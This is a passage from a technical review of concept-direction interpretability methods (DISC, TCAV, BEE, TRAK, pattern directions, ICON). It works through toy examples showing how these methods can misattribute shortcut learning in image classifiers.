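A low sensitivity also has other possible causes. In their slides, Wu and colleagues describe the final state as one in which training on different subsets wouldn't change how important the concepts are. They call this a "necessary condition" of an ideal model, but it isn't sufficient. A network that relied on a shortcut to the same degree everywhere would meet it, and so would one that had memorised its training pictures. Each picture's contribution contains the error *t_y* − *p_y*, so when the errors fall to zero, all the tendency scores do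 too.

The curve for ordinary training suggests that this network had not reached that point. Its sensitivity could stay high only if it still made errors on some training pictures, or if its activations had grown enough to offset small errors. Plotting both networks' training loss next to the sensitivities would help show how much of DISC's decline came from smaller errors. Plotting the sensitivities of concepts unrelated to the diagnosis would also help, because these should stay about the same if DISC reduced only the network's reliance on artefacts.

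### What adding up the epochs gains and loses

Summing over many epochs should give a steadier ranking of the concepts than a single measurement. The variance in one epoch comes from only two or three tendency scores, each estimated from a small batch and for one random pairing of the clusters. Over a whole run, these chance effects partly even out.

The noise doesn't cancel completely, because sensitivity is a variance and so is never negative. Suppose the contributions of individual pictures have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each batch has 16 pictures, as in training on ISIC. Each tendency score then has a standard error of 0.1. Even if a concept had the same influence in all three environments, its measured sensitivity would average about 0.007, and the sum would grow by about that much every epoch. Concepts whose contributions vary more between pictures would accumulate more noise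 and could rank higher for that reason alone.

The sum also includes early epochs, when the evidence of a shortcut may be clearest. For example, suppose one environment has a cat on a bed and another has a cat on grass. Each also has a dog, which has position 0 on both "bed" and "whiskers" and so contributes nothing. Both cats have position 2 on "whiskers", but on "bed" the cat on the bed has position 2 and the cat on grass has position 0. Early in training, the network gives both cats a probability of 50%. Later, after it has learned to use the bed, it gives 90% to the cat on the bed and still 50% to the cat on grass.

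| Epoch | Tendency scores for "bed" | Variance | Tendency scores for "whiskers" | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50 and 0 | 0.0625 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| Later | 0.10 and 0 | 0.0025 | 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.0400 |

In the early epoch, DISC sensitivity correctly singles out "bed". In the later epoch, "whiskers" has a sensitivity 16 times as high as "bed", although both cats have whiskers and the network's shortcut is the bed. The network now classifies the cat on the bed almost correctly, so it learns little more from that image. The cat on grass still produces a large error, which multiplies the sensitivity to every concept in that image, including whiskers.

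Over one early epoch and one later epoch, "bed" has a higher total than "whiskers" (0.065 versus 0.040). After a second later epoch, "whiskers" has the higher total (0.080 versus 0.0675). Which concept looks spurious therefore depends on the length of training.

The mathematical analysis in the paper doesn't capture this change. Wu and colleagues set the sensitivity of a spurious concept equal to the variance of its presence across environments. But in their expression for the gradient, the prediction error multiplies the concept's presence, as it does for cross-entropy. The two quantities are equal at the start of training if all the weights are zero, but they diverge as the network learns.

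The sensitivities also shrink very quickly as the network fits the training images. If the predicted probability of "cat" for an image of a cat rises from 60% to 99%, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.01. If all the errors shrank by the same factor of 40, the variance would fall by a factor of 1,600. On Waterbirds, where ordinary training fits every training image, the last epochs would probably add very little to the sum, even though the finished network relies on the background.

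Adding up the epochs also hides when a concept mattered. A sensitivity of 0.05 in each of the first 5 epochs and zero afterwards gives a total of 0.25, and so does a sensitivity of 0.0025 in each of 100 epochs. In the first case, the network may have relied on the concept briefly and then unlearned it. Unlearning can't reduce the total, and may increase it if some environments push the network away from the concept harder than others. The early part of the total may be irrelevant to a question about the finished classifier.

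Suppose we instead added up the tendency scores, each multiplied by the size of its training step. The sum would equal the net change in the class's weights along the concept direction, if that direction stayed fixed and the scores covered every training step. Learning and unlearning would cancel in this sum. DISC sensitivity can't be interpreted as a net change, because taking the variance discards the sign and the average.

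But DISC relearns the direction as the network changes, using 150 pictures of the concept and 150 comparison pictures. The "stripes" direction in epoch 50 may respond to different features from the one in epoch 1, when the network might not have represented stripes well. Separating those 300 pictures is weak evidence of a meaningful direction in a layer with 2,048 activations, but accuracy on held-out pictures in each epoch would show when the direction starts to represent stripes.

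The scale of the sensitivities can change too. Doubling the activations and halving the last layer's weights would leave the predictions unchanged but make every DISC sensitivity four times as high, so epochs with larger activations count for more in the sum. The class tied to a concept can also switch between epochs, because DISC chooses it again each time. Near the end of ordinary training, the average gradient over the whole training set is close to zero. If the environments are about equally large, the totals that decide the class are then also close to zero, and chance may determine which class is tied to the concept.

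We could fix some of these problems simply by computing the sensitivities of many random directions in each epoch and dividing each concept's sensitivity by their average. Doubling the activations or reducing all the errors uniformly would then make no difference. But this would not help with the whiskers, because there the errors shrink in only one of the two environments.

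## Other ways to follow concepts during training

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured held-out accuracy after every epoch for a large set of texture concepts, such as stripes, to see when a network starts to represent each one. Other researchers have asked which training pictures a concept comes from, which concepts the last layer's weights end up close to, and how the network's response to a property changes from one epoch to the next. Only some of these measurements show that the network uses a concept, rather than just encoding it in a layer.

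### How well each layer separates textures

Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs, dividing the learning rate by 10 every 30 epochs. After each epoch, they learned directions for the Broden textures at the end of each of the network's four blocks, using 100 random comparison sets. With all 48 textures, that comes to about 1.7 million directions.

On average, held-out accuracy rose during training. Both this accuracy and the network's accuracy on ImageNet test pictures jumped when the learning rate dropped. The early and middle blocks separated textures better than the last block, and the third block had the largest share of learned textures.

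They also ranked the textures in each block by the area under the accuracy curve, which is large when the block starts separating a texture well early in training. "Wave" ranked first in the first block, second in the second and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. A ranking shows only relative position, so "wave" may still have been fairly easy to separate in the last block.

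Schmalwasser and colleagues take the parallel rise as a sign that the network learns to use relevant concepts for its predictions. But both curves could rise because smaller training steps make all the weights less noisy. That would help both a texture classifier and the network's own last layer, even if they relied on different features. In the Dominoes experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, a probe could accurately identify what was in the bottom half of the picture even though the network's predictions didn't depend on it.

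The choice of pictures may also contribute. The textures came from Broden and the comparison pictures from ImageNet, so a network that got better at recognising ordinary ImageNet objects could separate almost any set of textures from them more easily. Comparing each texture with the other textures would test this. Even then, a direction that separates the pictures accurately might still not match the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) treats poor alignment with a concept as a separate problem from poor separability.

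To measure use as well, they could have computed directional sensitivities after each epoch, since they already had the directions.

### Which training pictures a concept comes from

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, looked for the training pictures that matter most to a layer's encoding of a concept. They used TRAK, which estimates how much each training picture influenced a model's output on another picture. TRAK uses random projections to compress the gradients that the two pictures produce, compares the compressed gradients, and combines the results from several separately trained networks.

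TRAK usually explains a class prediction. Konz and colleagues instead cut the network off at one layer, attached a linear probe for the concept, and applied TRAK to the probe's output. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet. The two concepts they studied were "snake", defined by 17 ImageNet classes, and a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background.

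For "snake", the highest-ranked pictures in an early layer had snake-like textures, while those in deeper layers showed whole snakes. Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-ranked pictures, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. Probe accuracy didn't change for either concept, even without the top 10,000 pictures, which were about 8% of the training set. They conclude that a concept comes from many examples rather than a few special ones.

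The result makes it unlikely that a handful of pictures is indispensable. But the probes were trained on the same pictures throughout, including about 2,190 of snakes, so a probe could still learn to pick out snakes from general features such as scales and curves, even if the network had seen far fewer snakes. The 10,000 removed pictures outnumber all the snake pictures in the training set by more than four to one, so it would help to know how many of them showed snakes. Removing every snake picture, and separately removing 10,000 random pictures, would show how much the network's own training on snakes contributes.

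The evidence for the other concept is weaker. Its test set had 20 pictures, so accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points. Konz and colleagues add that most training pictures may teach this concept, especially if the probe merely detects the edges of objects. They also found that TRAK gave most examples of a concept similar scores, so removing some of them should make little difference.

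The experiment compares finished networks, so it doesn't show when during training a picture mattered. It also measures only encoding, because the probe's output doesn't depend on the class logits. A shortcut could still depend on a small group of pictures. For example, a network might learn to recognise beds from thousands of photographs but link them to cats because of a few hundred. Removing those few hundred might then break the link without affecting a probe for beds.

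### Where training moves the class weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look for that link in the classifier's last layer. Their method, BEE, uses CLIP, which gives each picture or phrase a position, called its embedding, in a shared space. They keep CLIP fixed and train only a linear layer on top of it. The weights for each class start at the embedding of the class name, such as "landbird", and training moves them towards whatever else helps to predict the label.

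To get candidate concepts, they generate captions for the training pictures and extract key phrases. A language model and WordNet, a database of word meanings, then remove phrases related to the classes themselves. For class *k* and a concept with embedding *e*, the score is

*s_k* = *w_k · e* − min_*j* (*w_j · e*),

where *w_k* holds the trained weights for class *k*, and the second term is the lowest similarity between the concept and any class. An automatic cut-off then selects the highest-scoring concepts.

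This is closely related to directional sensitivity. In the linear layer, the logit for class *k* is 100 times the dot product of *w_k* and the picture's embedding. If *e* is the concept direction, the directional sensitivity is therefore 100 times *w_k · e* for every picture. BEE thus shows which concepts the trained layer would respond to, whereas a probe shows only what CLIP encodes.

Păduraru and colleagues describe BEE as following the drift of the weights, but its score uses only the final weights. Suppose "tree" has a similarity of 0.30 to the landbird weights both before and after training, while "bamboo" rises from 0.10 to 0.28. If both have a similarity of 0.05 to the waterbird weights, "tree" scores 0.25 and "bamboo" 0.23. "Tree" ranks higher even though training moved the weights only towards "bamboo". Subtracting the starting similarity would separate what the layer learned from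 what CLIP already associated with the class name. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that separating these two sources remains an open problem, though they think most of the correlations come from the training data.

The score also subtracts only the lowest similarity, so a concept such as "road" could score highly for dozens of vehicle classes among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even though the aim is to find concepts specific to one class.

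On Waterbirds, BEE selected concepts including "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds, and "water", "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds. To test its findings on ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same kind of animal with a suspect concept added. The last column shows the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the class BEE had linked to that concept.

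| Animal | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Linked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The peafowl result is convincing because the classifier nearly always gave the same wrong label, for an object that wasn't in the picture. In the two dog experiments, more than half the pictures got some other wrong label, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the extra clutter. Shrimp also look somewhat like lobsters, so confusing the two may not reflect a spurious correlation. Adding unrelated objects to the pictures would show how much clutter alone lowers accuracy.

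Other networks trained on ImageNet made similar mistakes, but at very different rates. A ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl among firemen in 30.1% of the pictures with older published weights and in 80.1% with newer ones. Some other networks got more than 99% right. The shortcut therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on the pictures in ImageNet.

BEE's main advantage over DISC is that it doesn't need pictures in which the correlation fails. Păduraru and colleagues removed all such pictures from the Waterbirds training set and then penalised the linear layer for being closer to one class than the other on BEE's concepts. This raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 57.9%. Random concepts that had passed the same filter gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from BEE's choice of concepts. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy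 only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

### Measuring the network's response at successive checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights from some point in training. BEE would be easy to repeat at every checkpoint, because CLIP's embeddings don't change and the concept directions would stay fixed. But Păduraru and colleagues report results only for the final weights.

An earlier method comes closer to following sensitivity through training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, compare two checkpoints and ask whether the change in a single unit helps a class. For one picture, let *a* be a layer's activations at the earlier checkpoint and Δ*a* the change in one unit's activations by the later one, with zeros for all the other units. With *h* for the rest of the earlier network, they compute

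*S(x)* = ∇*h(a)* · Δ*a*.

Like the TCAV score, the score is the share of the class's pictures for which this is positive. In the VGG16 network, one unit went from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and its score for "bow tie" was 0.92. More than 70% of the bow tie pictures in ImageNet show a person wearing one, so hands are a plausible shortcut.

Park and colleagues also tested whether these changes affected the later network's accuracy. They ranked the units in each layer by this score, divided them into four equal groups, and reset one group's activations to their earlier values while leaving the rest of the later network alone. Averaged over 100 classes, accuracy fell most when they reset the highest-ranked group. Resetting a random quarter of the units reduced accuracy less than resetting either of the top two groups, and resetting the lowest-ranked group sometimes improved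 it.

This is evidence of use, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on the answer. But it concerns how a unit changed between two chosen epochs, such as 21 and 207, rather than a concept the user defined in advance. A person has to name the concept by looking at pictures that activate the unit.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, start with a named property, but they change it in the image instead of learning a direction. They trained eight kinds of network to tell young faces from old ones, a task in which grey hair is a useful clue. After each of 100 epochs, they used an image-editing model to turn a young person's hair grey in small steps and measured how the prediction changed. Their score is the average absolute change per step, so if greying hair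 first moves the prediction towards "old" and white hair then moves it back towards "young", the two effects don't cancel.

For every kind of network, the version pretrained on ImageNet had a higher average score than the version trained from random weights. Part of that gap may reflect how well the networks learned the task. One SwinT-S trained from random weights ended with an accuracy of 50.25%, about the same as guessing.

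The scores also fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch. A DenseNet121 classified the unedited picture correctly after every epoch, but making the hair grey changed its answer after some epochs and not others, even late in training. Penzel and Denzler describe this as the network locally "forgetting" the property. The network's reliance on hair colour for this face varied during training, whereas the average separability of textures rose in FastCAV's experiment. The networks and tasks differ, and Penzel and Denzler's analysis centres on one test picture, so we can't tell how common such swings are. The result also depends on the editing model changing only the hair.

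A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that computes directional sensitivity along learned concept directions at successive checkpoints of an image classifier. The amount of computation required may be one reason. *E-TCAV* (2026) points out that TCAV becomes especially compute-intensive as part of training, and that its scores vary between runs and between layers. This variation would make a curve over epochs hard to interpret, though using the same example pictures at every checkpoint would reduce the variation.

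### What each method would miss

| Method | When it measures | What it shows | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | After every epoch | Encoding in a layer | A network that stops using a concept it still encodes |
| Weight drift, as in BEE | At the end of training | Use by the last layer | A shortcut that the layer learned and then dropped, or one that no caption mentions |
| Data attribution with TRAK | On finished networks | Which pictures support the encoding | A few pictures that link the concept to a class without teaching the concept itself |
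| Cumulative concept sensitivity | Every epoch, added into one total | How unevenly the training data push the last layer towards a concept | A shortcut that works equally well in every environment |

Retraining only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did on Waterbirds, would not change separability in the earlier layers, even if the classifier stopped relying on the background. BEE's score could reflect this change in reliance if it were applied to the retrained layer.

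## When a concept direction represents something else

A linear classifier can separate striped pictures from other pictures perfectly and still give a misleading concept direction. The classifier's direction depends on anything that helps tell the two sets apart, but measuring directional sensitivity requires the direction in which the activations move when only the stripes change. These two directions can differ even with unlimited example pictures.

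### Distracting signals

Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to stripes and to bright light, and the second responds only to bright light. If *c* is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and *n* is the effect of the light, the activations are (*c* + *n*, *n*).

Adding stripes to a picture moves its activations along (1, 0). But the best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second activation from the first, which leaves exactly *c*, so a linear classifier learns weights proportional to (1, −1). The second unit doesn't respond to stripes, but the classifier uses it to cancel out the light.

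Now suppose the class logit equals the second activation, so it doesn't depend on stripes. Its gradient is (0, 1), and its sensitivity along (1, 0) is correctly 0. But along the classifier's direction, (1, −1) scaled to length one, the sensitivity is −0.71 for every picture. The TCAV score would therefore be 0, which would wrongly suggest that stripes always count against the class. Using the classifier's direction can also miss a real dependence on stripes. If the logit were the sum of the two activations, adding stripes would raise it by 1, but its sensitivity along (1, −1) would be 0.

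Held-out accuracy would not reveal the mistake. If *n* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the direction (1, −1) classifies every new picture correctly, while (1, 0) gets only 69% right.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the word "distractor" for anything that affects the activations but is unrelated to the concept. They draw on earlier work in neuroimaging, which found that a linear classifier's weights reflect distractors as well as the signal. Their remedy is to reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label *t* from the activations, they predict each activation from the label, which gives the pattern direction

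*v* ∝ cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*).

For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference of means. In the example, it approaches (1, 0) as the number of pictures grows, because the light averages out.

The FastCAV paper argues for the difference of means differently, treating it as a simplification of Fisher's linear discriminant. In the two-unit example, Fisher's method would give (1, −1), which separates the pictures best but is the wrong direction for measuring sensitivity.

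Real distractors rarely cancel exactly. Suppose the shared light has a variance of 0.5 in each unit, and each unit also has its own noise with variance *σ*². A formula from Pahde and colleagues then gives the separating direction as (1, −0.5/(*σ*² + 0.5)). If *σ*² is also 0.5, the direction is (1, −0.5), which is 27 degrees away from the true one. Without the noise, it would be 45 degrees away.

The scale of the activations also matters. Suppose a concept raises two units equally and logistic regression gives them equal weights. If we multiply the first unit's activations by 10, the concept moves the activations along (10, 1), but the regression weights change to (0.1, 1) to compensate, which is 79 degrees away. The difference of means correctly changes to (10, 1). Rescaling all the units to a similar range before fitting reduces this error, but Pahde and colleagues point out that people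 often skip this step.

To test their argument on real networks, they made pairs of pictures with and without a concept by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of children's hands, and changing one body part of computer-generated birds. The difference between the two pictures' activations gives the true concept direction for that pair. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, and for all three image sets, the pattern direction was closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's was. As expected, the support vector machine separated the pictures better.

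Pahde and colleagues also used the birds to test TCAV scores. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and everything else about the bird was random, so an accurate network has to use that part. They measured how far the part's TCAV score was from 0.5. With pattern directions, the distance was 0.5, the maximum, for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while directions from linear classifiers gave smaller distances.

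This measure ignores the sign, so it rates a score of 0 as highly as a score of 1, even though 0 would mean that the yellow beak counts against its class. Every method reached the maximum for a ResNet-18, but this probably means little, because any direction normally scores 0 or 1 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet.

Pahde and colleagues still recommend linear classifiers for deciding whether a picture contains a concept. This matters for DISC because it multiplies a picture's error by its position along the concept direction. In the two-unit example, the position along (1, −1) depends only on the stripes, while the position along (1, 0) also depends on the light. DISC's support vector machine is therefore reasonable for checking whether errors correlate with stripes. The pattern direction would be better for measuring how training changes the logit's response to stripes. *Learning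 Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2026) makes the same distinction and presents a method that learns two directions for each concept.

### Concepts that occur together

Pattern directions remove a distractor only if it is unrelated to the concept. If most of the striped pictures were taken in bright light, brightness would not average out, and the difference of means would point partly towards it.

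Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. To study it, they built Elements, a synthetic image set in which each picture contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size and position. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", and one picture can belong to several classes. Because the researchers define the classes, they know which properties a perfect classifier needs.

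They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, every red object was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours. In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two directions learned for the same concept.

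Even the small similarity affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in the first two versions, but "red" had a high score only in the second. Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for "red" misleading. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so they think it is unlikely that the network used colour.

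The test shows that a triangle didn't have to be red for the network to recognise it. But every striped red object in this training set was a triangle, so red was useful evidence. The network could have learned to raise the logit in response to red even if it didn't need red to get the answer right. Showing it striped red squares, which it never saw in training, would help settle whether the score was wrong.

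A concept's direction can also be entangled with the absence of other concepts. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the direction for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A positive sensitivity to "red" could then mean that the network responds to the absence of blue rather than to red itself.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between all pairs of concept directions and checking that the results make sense. An unexpected similarity suggests that one concept's score may partly reflect the other concept. The check covers only the concepts someone thought to include, and it doesn't show which of two entangled concepts the network uses. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann and colleagues, 2023) studies the related problem of correlated concepts in networks designed to make their predictions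 from concepts.

### The choice of example pictures

Two people can study the same concept in the same network and get different answers because they used different pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023) that concept directions depend on this choice. Nicolson and colleagues found that changing only the comparison pictures can change the answer.

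They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and learned directions for features that doctors look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random skin photographs for comparison, the linear classifiers labelled only 50% to 65% of new pictures correctly. With photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. (The FastCAV paper found the opposite with chest X-rays.)

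The more accurate directions had a new problem. The direction for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the direction for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other concept's, although the two are opposites and should point in different directions. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both used the same comparison pictures.

Geometry supports this explanation. Both directions start from the average for lesions with no vascular structures, so both partly represent "has vascular structures". If the averages for the three groups were equally far apart, the difference-of-means directions for "regular" and "irregular" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Comparing regular structures directly with irregular ones would remove the shared part.

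This problem didn't show in the TCAV scores. Irregular features tended to have high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts, because one set was inaccurate and the other didn't seem to represent the concepts it was labeled with.

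These errors are accidental, but people can also distort concept scores deliberately, so an audit is more trustworthy if the auditors choose their own example pictures.

### Where the concept appears in the picture

Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's grid of activations into one list, so a concept direction can represent stripes in one part of the image rather than stripes in general.

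Suppose the grid has only a left and a right position, with one stripe-detecting unit at each. If all the example pictures have their stripes on the left, the concept direction is (1, 0). A class whose logit depends only on stripes on the right has gradient (0, 1), so its sensitivity to "striped" is zero.

To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the concept direction back into the grid and compute the length of the part at each position. A map of these lengths, which they call spatial norms, shows which parts of the image can contribute to the sensitivity. The average map was even when the concept could appear anywhere in the example pictures, but when they restricted the concept to one side, the map was close to zero on the other.

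Some of the melanoma network's photographs have black borders. The direction for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top of the image, although a border can appear on any side, so Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example pictures and learned the direction again. The map changed only slightly, but the linear classifier became more accurate, and more layers gave a significant TCAV score.

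Position can also be useful information. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". The direction for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score for this class, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from the scores of random directions. The network had correctly learned that location mattered, which a single direction for "striped" would not have shown.

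Averaging each unit's activations over the grid before learning the direction would remove most of the problem, but it would also remove this extra information. The activations that DISC uses in a ResNet-50 are already averaged this way.

### Different layers give different answers

Ideally, a concept would have the same effect on the output whichever layer we chose. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the activations *a* of one layer into those of a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call the directions *v₁* and *v₂* consistent if

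*f*(*a* + *v₁*) = *f*(*a*) + *v₂*

for every picture. In other words, a step along *v₁* in the earlier layer must have exactly the same effect as a step along *v₂* in the later one.

One common operation in neural networks, replacing negative numbers with zero, already rules this out. If *f* is this operation, adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 has no effect, so no single *v₂* can match both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent directions exist only if *f* is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats at intervals of exactly *v₁*, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

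In a late part of a ResNet-50, the directions for "striped" in two layers were more consistent with each other than random directions were, so they had something in common. But some mismatch remained even after the later direction was adjusted to minimize it.

A mismatch in the directions sometimes changed the conclusion. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers identified shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. In the melanoma network, "ruler" also changed from positive to negative between two layers. The accuracy of the linear classifier for "ruler" differed by less than one percentage point between those layers, so it was no basis for trusting one over the other.

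To measure how common such contradictions are, Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers had a TCAV score above the average for random directions. Their consistency score is 1 if all the significant layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. A score of 0.5 means three-quarters of them agree.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
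| Score of 0 (even split) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

Most layers give the same result for most pairs of concept and class, but results differ often enough that a finding from one layer needs checking in others. Nicolson and colleagues recommend learning directions for several layers. If the signs differ between layers and the directions are equally accurate, they draw no conclusion about the concept.

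### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

Some researchers use concept directions to build a new classifier rather than to examine an existing one. To build a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, they compute a score for each named concept from a trained network's activations, then train a final classifier on only those scores. The final classifier can be accurate even if the scores don't represent the named concepts.

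Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this doesn't follow, because random directions can give competitive accuracy too. A small example explains why. Suppose a layer has activations *a* and *b*, and someone computes two scores, "striped" = *a* + *b* and "furry" = *a* − *b*, without checking whether they have anything to do with stripes or fur. If the original logit was 2*a* + 3*b*, a final classifier can reproduce it exactly as

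2.5 × "striped" − 0.5 × "furry".

A reader would see a simple explanation in terms of two familiar concepts. In fact, the final classifier has only reconstructed the original activations.

A real layer may have thousands of units, but its activations often vary along far fewer dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, *m* random scores are enough to recover them exactly. High accuracy therefore shows that the concept layer has kept the information needed for the task, whatever its scores represent.

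They identify two reasons why a learned score may fail to match its name. The first is that the example pictures differ from the pictures in the task. A direction for "yellow" learned from photographs of fabric may not work well on birds. They adapt an existing result to limit the error this can cause:

error on the task's pictures ≤ error on the example pictures + ½ × divergence + smaller terms.

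The divergence measures how different the two sets of pictures are. It can be estimated by training a classifier to tell the sets apart. If the classifier does this easily, the score could be much less accurate on the task's pictures. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large divergence suggests that the direction may have failed but doesn't prove it. The formula also assumes that the concept means the same thing in both sets.

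The second reason applies when a model trained on images and text supplies the concept labels. Consistent mistakes in these labels don't cancel out the way random ones can. If the model labels every picture of the sky as containing clouds, the score for "clouds" will partly reflect blue sky.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring these problems directly, and report finding failures this way that didn't show up in accuracy. Similarly, better test results with DISC don't prove that its concept directions match their names.

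### Measuring many concepts together

All the methods so far learn a direction for one concept at a time. If a brain-disease model relies on a patient's sex, and sex is correlated with income, a direction for "income" may also appear important. *ICON decomposition*, which Rane, Simnacher and colleagues posted in August 2026, is meant to avoid this by analysing all the labelled concepts together. It measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the others and for the outcome, such as the diagnosis.

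The method uses partial least squares, which first finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It then removes what this pair explains and repeats the search until a new pair would add almost nothing.

Next, ICON divides the variance that each pair explains among the original concepts. It starts with the concept that has the largest weight in the pair, then credits each of the others only with the explained variance it adds. Suppose a weighted sum of activations has a correlation of 0.8 with sex, and income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex but no other connection to the activations. Separately, sex explains 64% of the variance and income explains 16%. If ICON starts with sex, sex still gets 64% but income gets 0%.

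This rule is a choice, because the data can't determine which of two correlated concepts should be credited with the variance they share. If the activations depended on both sex and income, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5 and the same correlation of 0.5 between them, the rule would assign 72% of the variance to sex and only 19% to income. ICON therefore reduces false alarms but can make a slightly weaker shortcut look much less important. Rane and colleagues chose the rule because they intend ICON as a screening tool.

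They first tested ICON on simulated brain images, where they could calculate each concept's true importance. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON's errors in the two layers before the output were 0.34 and 0.22. The best of the seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

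ICON's main advantage over linear probes was in scoring irrelevant concepts. When Rane and colleagues raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew to 8 to 12 times its original value. With ICON, it grew by at most 20%.

They also trained a VGG16 on photographs of skin lesions without microscope lenses. Then they inserted a lens into photographs, mostly of melanoma, and used these to audit the model. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly the lens correlated with melanoma. Among the named concepts and classes, the probe gave it up to 12%, and the scores based on concept directions stayed high. In a similar test with a timestamp, pattern directions still gave the timestamp about 9%, which fits the earlier point that these directions don't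 remove correlated concepts.

Rane and colleagues treat zero as the right answer in both tests because the network never saw these objects in training. That is plausible, though a network can still respond to a new object that resembles something it has learned. Stronger support comes from networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. As that share increased, the lens's importance at the output, as measured by ICON, rose from about 0% to 43%.

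In a real application, Rane and colleagues studied a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, which was right 60% of the time. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while the probe also pointed to body mass index and several other health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on a subsample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53%. This supports ICON's result, although the smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

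ICON describes how concepts vary with the activations and with the output across a set of pictures. It does not measure how the logit would respond to a change in the activations, so it complements directional sensitivity rather than replacing it. Rane and colleagues look for concepts that remain important from the early layers to the output. A concept that appears only in early layers, like the lens in the clean network, is probably one that the network encodes but does not use for its output. They also applied ICON while training a network to predict age from brain scans. In the early epochs, the concepts explained only a small share of the variance, and the patient's position in the scanner dominated that share. Age became the dominant concept later.

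The method needs every audit picture to be labelled for every concept, whereas a typical TCAV study uses a separate collection of pictures for each concept, such as striped or dotted ones. In the simulation, about 250 pictures were enough for a stable result. But Kumar (2026) notes in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that such labelling is costly and subjective, and that a fixed list of concepts may bias the explanation.

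ICON at least measures how much of the output variance the listed concepts leave unexplained. In the trained age-prediction network, age explained about 77% of the variance, and about 22% remained unexplained by age or any of the 30 concepts. Some of that 22% could come from an unlabelled shortcut or from a listed concept that the network represents nonlinearly. ICON can't yet distinguish between these.

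## What a sensitivity score says about causes

A bird classifier can give higher "waterbird" scores to pictures with water for two reasons. It may respond to the water, or it may respond only to the birds, which are mostly waterbirds in those pictures. We need to separate three quantities to tell these cases apart.

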